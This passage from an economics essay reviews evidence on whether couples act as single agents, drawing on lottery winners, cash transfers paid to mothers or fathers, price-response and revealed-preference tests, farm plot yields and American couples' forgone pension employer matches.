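One of the three lotteries sold scratch cards, which couples sometimes buy together, so it wasn't always clear whose prize it was. The other two, a subscription lottery and a type of savings account that pays prizes instead of interest, recorded a named owner. In those two, the gap between winner and spouse was wider, at 0.96 kronor per 100 won. If spouses responded alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

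Cesarini and colleagues found that the gap between winners' and spouses' reductions in earnings was even larger among couples in which both partners had taken part in the winning draw. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because people who play the lottery are keener than their spouses to stop working. In the two lotteries with named owners, couples behaved rather as if they kept separate finances. Winners kept about 80% of the couple's visible winnings and accounted for a similar share of the couple's reduction in earnings.

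In many bargaining models, a partner's influence depends on how well they would do after a divorce. Swedish law normally splits a couple's assets equally, so a prize helps both equally if they part, and these models don't explain why it should give the winner more influence. Cesarini and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which the alternative to agreement is an uncooperative marriage, where each partner looks after their own affairs. The winner controls the prize as long as the marriage lasts, and so has less need to give way. The researchers add that some noncooperative models might also fit. Couples can waste resources in those models, so the lottery results are good evidence against the unitary model but not for the collective one.

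### Experiments that pay mothers or fathers

Governments and researchers have since run experiments much like the one Lundberg and Pollak wanted. In 2010, Macedonia (now North Macedonia) began paying poor families whose children attended secondary school. It randomly divided its 84 municipalities into two equal groups. In one group the money went to the mother, and in the other to the head of the household, usually the father. A family could receive up to about $240 a year.

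Armand, Attanasio and colleagues (2020) report in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Conditional Cash Transfers on Household Expenditures* that two years later, food's share of the family budget was 4 to 5 percentage points higher in the mothers' municipalities. Food had taken 55% of the average budget at the start, when the two groups looked alike. The follow-up survey covered 830 two-parent families. Total spending was about the same in both groups, so the difference wasn't due to one group being richer. Families in the mothers' municipalities also seemed to spend less on clothes, alcohol and tobacco, but these gaps became insignificant after controlling for differences between the families.

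The effect may be larger for the families who took the money, because the estimate also includes the families who never enrolled in the program, about a quarter of the total. Armand and colleagues included them because leaving them out could have biased the randomized comparison.

Other experiments found that the recipient made little or no difference. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) studied small payments to poor rural families in Morocco. The government described the payments as support for education but did not require the children to attend school. School participation rose a lot, and it made almost no difference whether the program targeted mothers or fathers. In Burkina Faso, Akresh and colleagues found that paying mothers rather than fathers made little difference to how often families used preventive health services.

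In Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro randomly chose whether the husband or the wife would receive a grant from the charity GiveDirectly. The study covered 1,440 households in 120 villages, according to *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Families spent more after receiving a grant, but what they did with it depended little on who received it.

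### What the null results mean

The results from Morocco, Burkina Faso and Kenya are consistent with both income pooling and the collective model. In the collective model, the effect of switching the recipient is the product of how far the Pareto weight moves and how differently the partners would spend. If either is close to zero, the household's purchases will hardly change.

Suppose a couple spends all of its £2,000 monthly income, and a payment of £20 a month starts going to her instead of him. Her share of the income rises by one percentage point. Assume that each partner's weight is the share of the budget they control, as it was for the couple with the coffee and tea, and that her weight also rises by one percentage point. If she would spend 10 percentage points more of her money on food than he would, the household's food share rises by a tenth of a percentage point. A survey of a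 few hundred families could not detect so small a change.

The small size of the transfer is therefore one possible explanation for the result in Morocco. Another is that mothers and fathers agreed about school. The program made parents more likely to think education was worth the investment, and if both parents want their daughter in school, it doesn't matter which of them has more say. The same could be true of taking a baby to a clinic in Burkina Faso. Armand and colleagues point out that the study there didn't look at how families divided their spending, where disagreements might have shown up.

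In Morocco, naming mothers as the recipients may have done little to change who controlled the money. According to Armand and colleagues, husbands took over the payments meant for their wives, so the experiment compared fathers who received the money with fathers who received it slightly later. In Macedonia, Almås, Armand and colleagues measured how much money women would give up to receive the transfer themselves (*Measuring and Changing Control*).

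The Kenyan result is harder to explain away because the grants were large. They were worth either $404 or $1,525 after adjusting for local prices. A typical household consumed about $158 a month, so the smaller grant covered more than two months' consumption and the larger one more than nine. If the recipient's influence depends on the money they bring in, grants of this size should have changed it. The comparison between husbands and wives used only the households that got money, so it could have missed a modest difference. The couples may also have wanted similar things, or each partner's influence may have depended on something more lasting than a grant, such as land or the attitudes of relatives. Or many of these couples may simply have pooled their income. Fisher cites a study by Braido and colleagues that found evidence of pooling in Brazil, the country where Thomas had rejected it.

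Even real income pooling wouldn't establish the unitary model. The couple who paid separately for their heating pooled their income perfectly, yet they had separate preferences and wasted money. The same could be true of a Kenyan couple who both pay toward food and school fees.

### How strong the case against pooling is

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden and Macedonia, where chance decided who got the money and outcomes still differed by recipient. The British results support the same conclusion and are hard to explain by coincidence, because two reforms a generation apart both changed what families bought. The studies from Brazil and South Africa add much less evidence than the size of their estimates suggests.

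All these results are averages. If paying mothers changes the average family's food share, at least some families don't pool their income, but most might still pool it. That is enough to provide a counterexample to the claim that every unexploited agent has a single utility function, but not to show how groups usually behave. The Kenyan results are a reason to be cautious about generalizing.

The size of the Macedonian effect is also puzzling. The transfer was about 1,000 denars a month, and the basic state benefit for a family of five was at most 4,500. Suppose the transfer made up a fifth of a family's spending and shifted a fifth of the weight in its decisions from the father to the mother. For the food share to rise by 4 to 5 points, mothers would have to devote 20 to 25 points more of their money to food than fathers would. They might, or having her own money might raise a mother's influence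 by more than the amount suggests. But families might also treat a payment to the mother as grocery money, much as the Moroccan families seem to have treated a payment labeled for education as school money. A person living alone could do the same by keeping cash for food and rent in separate jars. A family that did this would fail the pooling test even if its members all wanted the same things.

Someone defending the coherence argument could still call such a household a single agent whose tastes depend on who receives the money. Experiments that change only the recipient can't rule this out. To test it, economists have to look at how purchases respond to prices, as Browning and Chiappori did for couples in Canada.

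## Studies of household spending and prices

If a household were a single agent whose tastes depend on who earns the money, its responses to prices should still satisfy Slutsky symmetry as long as the partners' income shares did not change. Browning and Chiappori tested this in 1998 with Canadian budget surveys of 2,428 couples, 2,173 single women and 2,044 single men.

### Canadian couples and singles

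No household faces every combination of prices, so Browning and Chiappori fitted a formula that predicts how a household divides its budget among eight categories of goods at any prices. They then checked whether the formula's price responses were symmetric.

With eight categories, symmetry amounts to 21 restrictions. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how badly the data fit the restrictions, should be about 21 if they are true. For couples it was 49.4, and chance would produce a value that high only about 0.05% of the time. For the two groups of singles, chance would produce departures as large as those observed 74.7% and 29.7% of the time, so there was no evidence that single people violated symmetry.

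The singles act as a control group. Couples might fail the test because the formula is wrong or the price data are poor, even if each couple behaves like one person. In that case, singles should probably fail too, and each group of singles was nearly as large as the group of couples.

Browning and Chiappori also tested the conditions that the collective model imposes on couples, and could not reject any of them. These conditions are easier to meet. With eight categories, the rank condition on price responses imposes only 10 restrictions, about half as many as symmetry does.

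Browning and Chiappori added two caveats. The first is that a stricter statistical criterion would have kept the unitary model. Even a tiny departure can be statistically significant in a large sample, so some statisticians use criteria that get stricter as the sample grows. One of these, the Bayesian information criterion, would require a chi-squared of about 164 to reject 21 restrictions in a sample of 2,428. The second is that the two models implied nearly the same price elasticities (the percentage change in purchases when a price rises by 1%). A tax official who treated Canadian couples as single agents would therefore have predicted their response to a new tax about as well as one who didn't.

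The Canadian results depart slightly from symmetry, but someone who, like Levine, expects capable agents to maximize expected utility only approximately could accept them without changing their mind.

### Surveys with a single set of prices

Good price data are scarce, so most later studies checked instead whether two distribution factors affected all purchases in the same proportions.

Most studies of how families allocate money, time and land have favored efficiency, including 13 of the 20 listed in Naidoo (2014), *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family*. Among the 13 are a 1993 study of spending in France by François Bourguignon and three co-authors, and two studies of PROGRESA, the Mexican program that paid mothers, one by Gustavo Bobonis in 2009 and one by Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene in 2014. PROGRESA is an unusually good distribution factor because the government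 chose at random which villages would get the money first.

Angelucci and Garlick (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregation*, reached a different conclusion with data from the same program. Their two distribution factors were eligibility for the payments and the proportion of women in the local population, which affects how easily each partner could find another partner. They left out families with children about to start secondary school, because the program could change those families' spending by keeping the children in school. They rejected both the unitary model and efficiency across 13 categories of spending.

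When Angelucci and Garlick split the sample by the age of the household head, they rejected efficiency for the younger half but not for the older half. (The paper's abstract has the two groups the other way round.) If this is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether households in general are efficient, since some groups of households may be efficient and others not, even in the same villages. Angelucci and Garlick also suggest that if families can't avoid waste, less closely tied groups may find it even harder, because family members know a lot about each other, usually care about each other and find it hard to leave.

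The rejection could have an explanation other than waste. PROGRESA required the mothers to attend classes on health and nutrition. If the classes changed what mothers wanted to buy, the program changed preferences as well as influence, and even an efficient family could fail the test.

### Testing without a formula

All of these tests depend on a formula for how spending responds to prices or income, and the wrong formula could make a correct model fail. The *revealed preference* method avoids this problem by looking for contradictions among the choices themselves.

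Suppose coffee costs £1 a unit in January and tea costs £2, and a household spends £50 on 10 units of coffee and 20 of tea. In February the prices swap, and it spends £50 on 20 units of coffee and 10 of tea. February's basket would have cost only £40 in January, so a single person choosing January's basket must have preferred it. But January's basket would have cost only £40 in February, so the same person must have preferred February's. These preferences contradict each other, so no fixed utility function fits both choices.

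The general test, called the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, also covers chains of choices. If a household chose basket 1 when it could have afforded basket 2, and basket 2 when it could have afforded basket 3, then it must not have chosen basket 3 when basket 1 was cheaper. A set of choices passes the test if and only if some utility function fits all of them.

Two people can make the January and February choices without waste. If A drinks only coffee and B only tea, as before, then A controlled £10 of the budget in January and £40 in February, and B controlled the rest.

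Economists don't usually know which partner consumed what, so they have to search for a split of the purchases that makes each partner's choices consistent. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) shows how to do this using only prices and total purchases, even when the partners share some goods or care about what the other consumes. A couple's choices fit the collective model if and only if at least one such split exists. For shared goods, economists also have to divide the price between the partners according to how much each would be willing to pay.

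There are infinitely many ways to split a couple's purchases, so nobody can check them all. The researchers instead use two shortcuts:

1. Try out every hypothesis about which partner preferred which basket. If they all lead to a contradiction, no split can work, and the couple fails.
2. Try a limited set of simple splits. If one makes both partners consistent, the couple passes.

Some spending patterns could not come from any efficient couple, whatever the two people's tastes. Suppose that in each of three months, a different one of coffee, tea and cake costs £3 a unit and the other two cost £1. Each month the household spends its £30 on 10 units of the expensive one. It could have bought the other two months' baskets together for £20.

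Two people have at most two favorite months between them, so at least one of the three months is nobody's favorite. In that month they could have bought the baskets from their favorite months, divided each as they did at the time, and had at least £10 left over. Both would have been better off. So the couple was wasteful whatever A and B like, as long as their tastes didn't change and they always prefer more to less. A household of three could make the same choices efficiently if a different person was in charge each month.

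This example is as small as possible, because a couple can fail only with at least three goods and three observations.

### Russian couples

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied the method to a Russian survey of the same households, conducted eight times between 1994 and 2003. They studied 108 single people and 148 couples without children, all employed, and sorted their purchases into 21 categories, such as bread and rent. Because they tested each household separately, they didn't need Browning and Chiappori's assumption that different households have similar tastes.

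All 108 singles passed the test for a single chooser, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) failed it. Every couple passed the test for two efficient partners.

The researchers then asked how far influence would have to shift to explain the 31 failures. They gave one partner a fixed fraction of everything the couple bought and the other the rest, but let them swap shares between observations. A 50% share for each is the same as the unitary model. At the other extreme, one partner gets everything each time, so the two take turns as dictator.

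Cherchye and colleagues also simulated shoppers who divided each household's actual budget at random, to see how demanding these tests were. If random shoppers nearly always pass a test, a real household's passing it is weak evidence.

| Smaller share | Couples failing, out of 148 | Random shoppers failing | Chance that at least one of 148 random shoppers fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unitary) | 31 | 12.6% | 100% |
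| 49.5% | 19 | 11.7% | 100% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.9% | 100% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.1% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.2% | 96.3% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.3% | 38.3% |
| 0% (taking turns) | 0 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

Tiny shifts in influence can explain many of the failures. Of the 31 couples who didn't fit the unitary model, 12 fit once each partner's share was allowed to vary between 49.5% and 50.5%. As in Canada, most couples who didn't behave like one person came close to doing so.

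Departures this small could also come from errors in the data. The survey recorded only one week's purchases in each round, the prices were regional averages, and the test treats these numbers as exact. But the singles' data had the same faults, and none of the 108 singles failed. If random shoppers with singles' budgets would also fail about 13% of the time, 108 of them would almost never all pass. So the contrast between singles and couples is good evidence against the unitary model, even though most couples passed that test too.

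The 79% pass rate among couples is little evidence for the unitary model, since simulated random shoppers passed the same test 87% of the time. The couples' lower rate is odd. Perhaps shifts in influence made their choices inconsistent in ways that random shopping rarely is, or the simulation was a poor imitation of people's weekly shopping.

### Whether singles are a fair comparison

Cherchye and colleagues took the singles' perfect record of consistency as a sign that people's tastes had stayed the same over those years. If so, a couple's inconsistency must come from a shift in influence between the partners, not a change in either partner's tastes. This assumes that partners' tastes are about as stable as single people's.

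Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested a related assumption, that people in couples and single people have the same mix of preferences. He couldn't compare them directly, because surveys record what a couple buys, not what each partner wants. Instead, he asked whether a single man and a single woman, keeping their own preferences, could have made the same purchases as an efficient couple. If the two populations have the same mix of preferences, there should be enough suitable singles to replace everyone in a couple.

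Hubner rejected the assumption that single people and people in couples have the same preferences, using Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. The Russian data came from the same survey that Cherchye and colleagues had used. Living together may change what people want, or people who find partners may already have been different. Waste could also explain part of the result, because Hubner's method interprets what couples buy using the collective model, which assumes that couples are efficient.

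This makes the singles a less reliable control group, but they are still usable because the two groups can have different tastes as long as those tastes are equally stable. However, if moving in with someone changes a person's tastes, it may keep changing them for years. A couple whose tastes changed between 1994 and 2003 could fail the unitary test without any shift in influence between the partners.

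### What passing the efficiency tests is worth

Passing a test is evidence that couples are efficient only if efficient couples are more likely to pass than inefficient ones. The collective tests often have very little *power*, economists' term for a test's ability to reject a false hypothesis.

In the Russian study, every efficient couple would pass the most general test. Any couple who fit the "taking turns" version would also pass it, since taking turns is one way of being efficient. Random shoppers fail the "taking turns" version only 0.05% of the time, so they can't fail the general test more often than that. A group of 148 random shoppers would therefore all pass the general test at least 92.5% of the time. All 148 couples in the study passed, but that result is at most 1.08 times as likely if they are efficient as if they shop at random, so it is hardly any evidence that they are efficient.

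Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010), in *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, acknowledge that the general model may be too permissive for the data to reject. They therefore test stricter versions, and most of the Russian couples fit those too. The result in the 40% row of the table is stronger evidence than the general result, because 148 shoppers choosing at random would all pass that version less than 4% of the time.

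They also tried a version in which the shares could change only when a couple's choices would otherwise become inconsistent. Every couple passed this version when the partners took turns as dictator, although random shoppers failed it about 10% of the time. But 117 couples had never been inconsistent, so for them this was just the unitary test they had already passed. Those couples probably account for nearly all of the extra power.

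Even a powerful test against random shopping is a poor test for waste, because wasteful couples don't shop at random. The couple who each paid too little toward the heating would pass every test in the table, because they had steady habits and responded sensibly to prices.

### A test that rejects efficiency

Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2017), in *Is consumption efficiency within households falsifiable?*, argue that economists have often misused the distribution factor test. The standard version assumes that at least one factor affects every kind of spending, but they found only two papers in which this was true.

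They propose an "all or nothing" test instead. In an efficient couple, each good must respond either to all of the distribution factors or to none of them. Suppose a rise in A's income share makes a couple buy more coffee and less tea but doesn't affect cake, while a new divorce law makes them buy more coffee and less cake but doesn't affect tea. This couple fails the test. Their response to the income share shows that how much tea they buy depends on the Pareto weight, so if the law acts by moving that weight, it should affect tea too.

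The standard test can miss this kind of violation. It compares the ratio of the two effects across goods, and for cake the effect of the income share is close to zero. Dividing by a number that small gives the ratio a very large margin of error, so the difference between cake and coffee may not be statistically significant. Dauphin and colleagues add that the usual statistical procedure can give different answers when researchers write the same condition in a different algebraic form.

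They applied both tests to a survey of very poor households in rural Burkina Faso, which one of them had conducted. They couldn't reject efficiency for monogamous couples with the standard test. Their own test rejected it both for these couples and for households with two wives, even after they allowed for a third decision maker.

Dauphin and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier papers and judged that only four were consistent with efficiency by the new test. This count is less convincing than the Burkina Faso result because the review, which they call informal, was based on which effects were statistically significant in each paper. Suppose the divorce law has twice the effect of the income share on every good, as it could in an efficient couple. In a modest sample, the law's effects might be significant while the income share's smaller effects are not, and the couple would seem to fail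 the test. To avoid relying on significance alone in Burkina Faso, the researchers also tested directly whether one weight could account for all the effects together, and that test rejected efficiency as well.

Another study of Burkina Faso reached a different result. Rangel and Thomas (2019), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, measured each person's bargaining power by the farm plots they owned. They found that spending was consistent with efficiency in households headed by a monogamous couple with no adult sons at home. Spending in more complicated households was also consistent with efficiency once the model allowed more than two people to influence decisions. The two studies used different data and different distribution factors, so each could be right about its own sample, but together they make it hard to say much about households in Burkina Faso in general.

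### Uncooperative couples who pass

Naidoo showed that some wasteful couples meet the same condition as efficient ones, so a better statistical procedure doesn't help tell them apart. In his model, partners pay separately toward a shared good and buy too little of it, like the couple with the heating. Divorce laws and local marriage prospects can affect how much of the couple's wealth each partner controls. Economists who can't observe that division see only that these factors change what the couple buys.

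All of the factors act through one number, A's share of the wealth, so the ratio of any two factors' effects is the same for every purchase. The same is true when they act through an efficient couple's Pareto weight. Both kinds of couple are therefore equally likely to pass this test, so passing it is no evidence for efficiency over this kind of waste. At most, it shows that a single number can account for all the factors' effects.

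Naidoo also proved that better use of the same data can't fully solve the problem. When every household faces the same prices, some spending patterns fit both efficient and inefficient households, so no test can accept every efficient household and reject every inefficient one. He concludes that comparing households' total spending at one set of prices can't show whether families are efficient, not that they are generally wasteful.

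### The best replies

Chiappori and Naidoo later confirmed in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that when prices don't vary, any spending pattern an uncooperative couple can produce is also possible for some efficient couple. The reverse is false, because when distribution factors affect an uncooperative couple's spending, each shared good has only one contributor. This restricts how the couple's purchases can change, and efficient couples usually violate the restrictions.

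Economists can therefore assume that couples don't cooperate and see whether the data contradict that, instead of assuming efficiency and testing it. Rejecting that assumption would be evidence against a particular kind of waste. The researchers have to know that at least one good is shared, but they don't need to observe who controls the money.

Daniela Del Boca and Christopher Flinn took a similar approach with American data on paid work and housework, fitting a cooperative and an uncooperative model to the same couples. By Naidoo's account, they found that more than three quarters of the couples were efficient, at least within a single period. Naidoo points out that their method attributes unexplained differences between couples to differences in tastes, in skill at housework and in what each partner would accept, so the estimate depends on getting those differences right.

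Defenders of efficiency have another reply, based on price data. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, asked what Browning and Chiappori would have found in Canada if the couples had been uncooperative. For an efficient couple, the departure from symmetry has rank at most one, because only one weight can change. For an uncooperative couple in which both partners pay toward every shared good, it can have rank two. So the Canadian test could have detected some inefficient couples but would have missed others. The rank falls to one if the partners have identical preferences, and the departure disappears for some simple preferences, such as those of the couple who underpaid for heating.

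But the couples in that model pool their income as long as both partners contribute to every shared good. The Canadian couples apparently didn't, because their spending changed with the wife's share of the income. If they were uncooperative, some of their shared goods probably had only one contributor. Lechene and Preston expect such couples to depart from symmetry in a more complicated way, with a still higher rank. Browning and Chiappori found no sign that more than one weight was needed.

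This makes the Canadian study better evidence for efficiency than the many studies that used distribution factors alone, but it still only failed to reject efficiency. The couples' whole departure from symmetry was so small that it would not have counted under a stricter criterion, and a second component could easily go undetected in a departure that small. Naidoo's suggestions for better tests include recording what each partner consumes and studying what households produce, such as the crops on a family farm, where waste can show up as a smaller harvest.

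## Studies that look directly for waste inside households

If a farming family could grow more grain with the land, labor and manure it already has, everyone in the family could have a little more. This is true whatever they like to eat and whoever has the most say, so researchers can look for this kind of waste without knowing what anyone in the family wants. They can also look for it in savings, where a couple may be able to earn more interest just by moving deposits from one account to another.

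### Wives' and husbands' plots in Burkina Faso

In many West African families, husbands and wives farm separate plots. *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1995) uses a survey of 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso. Over three farming seasons in the early 1980s, interviewers visited about every ten days and recorded the labor, manure and harvest on each of 4,655 plots. The households' average income was less than $100 per person a year.

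The test relies on diminishing returns: the first cartload of manure on a plot adds more grain than the tenth. Suppose a husband and wife have identical plots of millet, and his gets ten cartloads while hers gets none. Moving one cartload to her plot would add more millet there than his would lose, and the couple could share the extra so that both gained. An efficient household should therefore treat similar plots alike, whoever controls them.

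Udry compared plots in the same household that grew the same crop in the same year, and allowed for differences in size, soil, slope and location. Yields on women's plots were about 30% lower. Men and children worked less on women's plots, and almost all the manure went to men's. Women didn't seem to be worse farmers, since he found no significant difference between what men and women produced from the same inputs.

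The household's loss was much smaller than the 30% gap in yields because women's plots averaged only a tenth of a hectare, against about three quarters of a hectare for men's, and because manure moved to a wife's plot would no longer help her husband's. Udry estimated that by moving labor and manure between plots, households could have grown 5.89% more of the crops that both men and women grew. The published version, Udry (1996), puts the loss at about 6% of output.

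A 6% loss is large for people this poor, but the loss across households was larger. By the same method, a village could have grown 13% more crops by moving labor and manure between households. So families were not fully efficient, but they were closer to it than the village, where ties were weaker.

### Land rights and hidden differences between plots

The case for waste depends on whether the plots were alike, and a later study from Ghana suggests how they might have differed. Goldstein and Udry (2008), in *The Profits of Power*, followed about 240 couples for two years in an area where farmers grow maize and cassava together. Wives again made much less profit per hectare than their husbands on similar land.

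Farmers there keep the soil fertile for these crops by leaving land *fallow* (unplanted) for several years instead of using fertilizer. Husbands left their plots fallow for longer than wives did, and once Goldstein and Udry accounted for this, the gap in profits between husbands and wives disappeared.

Wives had a good reason to plant again sooner. Most land belongs to extended families, whose leaders decide who may farm it. They almost never take a plot away while crops are growing on it, but they may give a fallow plot to somebody else. For each year a plot lay fallow, men with a position of local power, such as lineage head, had about a 20% chance of losing it if it was their own extended family's land. The chance was over 40% for women without such a position who farmed land from outside their extended family.

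Soil scientists recommend a fallow of six to eight years in this area. If the yearly risk stays the same, the man has about a 26% chance of still having his plot after six years. The woman has about a 5% chance, so it would make little sense for her to leave her plot fallow that long.

The same pattern appeared among plots that belonged to one person. People with local positions left their own extended family's land fallow over two years longer than their other plots, presumably because their position protected it better. Disagreement between spouses could not explain this. Goldstein and Udry roughly estimated that leaving all of a household's plots fallow for the same length of time would raise average farm profits by about a quarter, though with a wide margin of error. So the loss may be large, but it seems to come from the local system of land rights, which a couple can't change by cooperating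 better.

If women's plots in Burkina Faso also had less time to recover, their soil may have been poorer in ways the survey missed, and putting less labor into them might have made sense. It is harder to explain why they got so little manure, since poor soil is usually a reason to add it.

Rangel and Thomas raised a more general doubt about using farm yields to test for waste. In their 2014 survey, women's plots yielded about 25% less than similar plots owned by men in the same household. They then ran a similar test comparing plots owned by the same person. Interviewers hadn't told people to list their plots in any particular order, so after allowing for crop and plot characteristics, the last plot on a person's list should have been as productive as the others, but its yield was 9.2% lower.

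Taken at face value, this would mean that farmers waste resources even when dividing them among their own plots, where they have nobody to bargain with. Rangel and Thomas think it more likely that plots differ in ways that farmers know about and surveys don't record. A farmer who puts more work into the better plot is being efficient, but looks wasteful to an economist who can't see that the plot is better.

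Hidden differences of about this size between spouses' plots would explain only around a third of the gap between women and men. The differences could be larger, since husbands and wives often get their land in different ways. The gap was also smaller, at 14%, among monogamous couples with no other adults at home, and Rangel and Thomas couldn't distinguish it from zero. The farm studies therefore give reason to suspect waste but don't establish it.

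### Spouses who pay for control

In an experiment, the researcher decides what each choice pays, so hidden differences in soil or skill are not a problem. Nava Ashraf (2009) ran an experiment in the Philippines on how spouses handle money when they can hide their choices from each other. Simone Schaner (2015) offered couples savings accounts with different interest rates, so a couple could earn less by saving in the wrong one. According to *Efficiency in Household Decision Making* (Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea, 2023), both studies, and one by Almås and her co-authors in Macedonia, found that some spouses prefer a smaller amount they control alone to a larger amount they control jointly with their partner.

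Suppose a woman can have £80 paid to her or £100 paid to her husband, and she takes the £80. That may be her best choice if she would get only £50 of the £100. But the couple has lost £20. If he took the £100 and gave her £85, she would be £5 better off and he would be £15 better off. They need a way for her to be sure he will hand over the £85.

These experiments show that couples can waste money in this way. They are weaker evidence about how often couples do so in ordinary life, where the sums may be larger and the partners have years to work out an arrangement.

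### American couples' pensions

Choukhmane and colleagues looked for waste in how American couples save for retirement. Many US employers offer a retirement account and add money of their own, called the *employer match*, when the employee saves. Some employers match more generously than others, so a husband and wife who each have an account can get more from their employers by saving first in the account with the better match.

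The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Do Married Couples Coordinate Their Retirement Savings?*, a summary by two of the researchers, describes a couple with two different matches. One employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, up to 3% of salary. The other adds 50 cents for every dollar, up to 6% of salary. Suppose the wife has the first kind of match, the husband has the second, and each earns $50,000. They save $3,000 a year between them:

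| | Into her account | Into his account | Employers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they do | $0 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Best use of the same savings | $1,500 | $1,500 | $2,250 |

The difference, $750, is their *forgone match*. A couple's forgone match is the largest match they could get from their total savings, minus the match they actually get. They could collect it without saving any more. The match follows the employer's written formula, so the researchers didn't have to estimate it, as they would the yield of a field.

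Employers describe their matching contributions in documents they file with the government each year, and the researchers turned these descriptions into formulas for more than 6,000 retirement plans, covering about 40 million employees. Joint tax returns showed who was married to whom, and employers' wage reports showed how much each person saved. The main analysis covered about 185,000 couples in 2015.

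Choukhmane and colleagues left out couples who might have had a good reason to avoid the higher match. For example, they included only people who had worked long enough to keep all of the employer's money, because an employee who leaves a job early may have to give some of it back. They also left out couples with large age differences, because the older partner can usually start withdrawing savings without a penalty sooner.

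Of the remaining couples, 19.3% missed some match, losing an average of $757 a year, or about 13% of what they were saving. The median loss was $383, but a tenth of these couples lost more than about $1,900. Many missed out even when the best plan was simple. In one small group, couples needed only to put all their contributions into the account of the spouse with the higher match. When one employer matched at 50% and the other at 100% or more, 57% of these couples failed to do this.

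### How many couples coordinate

A couple can get the full match without ever discussing it, for instance if each partner happens to save enough to use up their own. The researchers therefore needed to know how often two people would miss out if they ignored each other completely. They made up artificial couples in two ways. In one, they gave each married person a new partner of the same sex and age as the real one, with similar earnings. In the other, they paired single people who resembled the members of real couples. They also followed real couples before and after marriage or divorce:

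| Pairs | Share missing some match |
|---|---|
| Married couples in the main analysis | 19.3% |
| Married people with new partners | 33.1% |
| Pairs of single people | 33.6% |
| Future spouses, four years before marriage | 31.5% |
| The same couples, four years after marriage | 17.7% |
| Married couples, four years before divorce | 20.1% |
| The same couples, four years after divorce | 33.9% |

Real couples miss some of the match much less often than artificial couples do (about 19% compared with 33%), so some of them must be coordinating, but most probably aren't. If couples who coordinate never miss any match, and the rest miss some as often as artificial couples do, then about 58% of couples fail to coordinate, because 58% of 33% is about 19%. The exact figure depends on both assumptions, and it would be lower if some couples try to coordinate but make a mistake.

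The losses also last. Of the couples who missed some match in a given year, 70% missed some again the next year and 42% did so seven years later. When couples stopped missing out, it was usually because their total saving had changed; only 11% moved the same savings to the better account. In a simulation based on these patterns, failing to coordinate left couples with an average of about $14,000 less at age 65.

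This finding contradicts both the unitary model and the collective model, so it doesn't favor one over the other. A household with one utility function would take the extra money, and so would an efficient couple with separate preferences, since they could divide it in a way that benefits both. The finding even contradicts versions of the collective model in which couples can't make binding promises about the future, because couples in those versions still waste nothing within a single period.

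These couples followed a dominated plan, as step 1 of the coherence argument would lead us to expect. But they seem to have been under little pressure to stop, which counts against step 2. They were richer than average, faced the same decision every year, and often lost money for years.

### Mistakes and deliberate choices

Choukhmane and colleagues found that couples missed out on the match about equally often however much they had to lose. They measured each couple's stakes as the difference between the best and worst match it could get from its savings. The share who missed out was about the same even when the stakes were above $6,000 a year or 5% of the couple's earnings. If couples missed the match because the money wasn't worth the trouble, that share should have fallen as the stakes rose.

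Old decisions left unchanged don't alone explain the forgone match either. Among couples in which both partners had recently changed how much they saved, 9.4% reduced their forgone match and 8.1% increased it. The losses also didn't come from trying to save equal shares of pay, because couples who did that were less likely to forgo match money.

The researchers surveyed about 1,000 married Americans with retirement plans. Each person divided an imaginary sum between their own account and their spouse's, which had different match rates. About 40% did not get the full match. The researchers then told these people they could have gotten more and asked whether they had known. About 45% had made a mistake, 48% had given up the money deliberately, and the reason was unclear for the rest.

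Most of those who hadn't known were willing to change their answer. Among respondents who had a retirement plan and whose spouse also had one, 36% said they hadn't considered that coordinating might bring in more money. People who knew less about finance also did worse. Of those who got at most two of five financial questions right, 64% missed some of the matching money, compared with 25% of those who got all five right.

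One person with a single set of preferences can also make mistakes like these. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research finding that borrowers with several credit cards often fail to pay off the one with the highest interest rate first. A single person with two retirement accounts might easily make the same mistake as a couple, so we can't attribute all of the couples' losses to a couple being a composite agent.

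The deliberate choices are more relevant to that question. Some people said they wanted to be financially independent or that their spouse was bad with money, while others thought an equal split was fairer or worried about divorce. In every US state, a divorcing couple normally shares the retirement savings from their marriage, regardless of whose account they are in. But 34% of people in the survey thought each spouse would keep their own. Of these, 28% deliberately gave up some match, compared with 15% of those who expected to share the savings or divide them in some other way.

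The tax records suggest that trust matters in real life too. Couples who later divorced were more likely to miss out on some of the match, even after allowing for income and other differences. Couples who had a mortgage, or who had shared a bank account before they married, were less likely to miss out. These differences were only about two percentage points, though, and divorce, mortgages and shared accounts are rough measures of a couple's commitment.

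The even split between mistakes and deliberate choices may not hold for real couples. In the survey, one person decided alone how to divide imaginary money. A real spouse would usually have to persuade their partner, and might think harder about several thousand real dollars.

### Waste that a couple cannot avoid

Udry suggested that wives in Burkina Faso don't lend land to their husbands because they might never get it back. A family's right to land there depends on using it, and someone who borrows a plot for long enough may end up controlling it. He thought the same might happen between spouses. A wife also couldn't easily hire her husband to work on her plot, since she would have trouble checking how hard he worked.

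Apps and Rees (2008), in *Testing the Pareto Efficiency of Household Resource Allocations*, base an objection on this explanation. They accept that the households lost output but argue that a household may still be maximizing a *household welfare function* (like Samuelson's, but with weights that can change) and doing as well as its circumstances allow. Economists call such an outcome *second best* because it falls short of the best imaginable one. An observed loss therefore doesn't show that the household could have done better.

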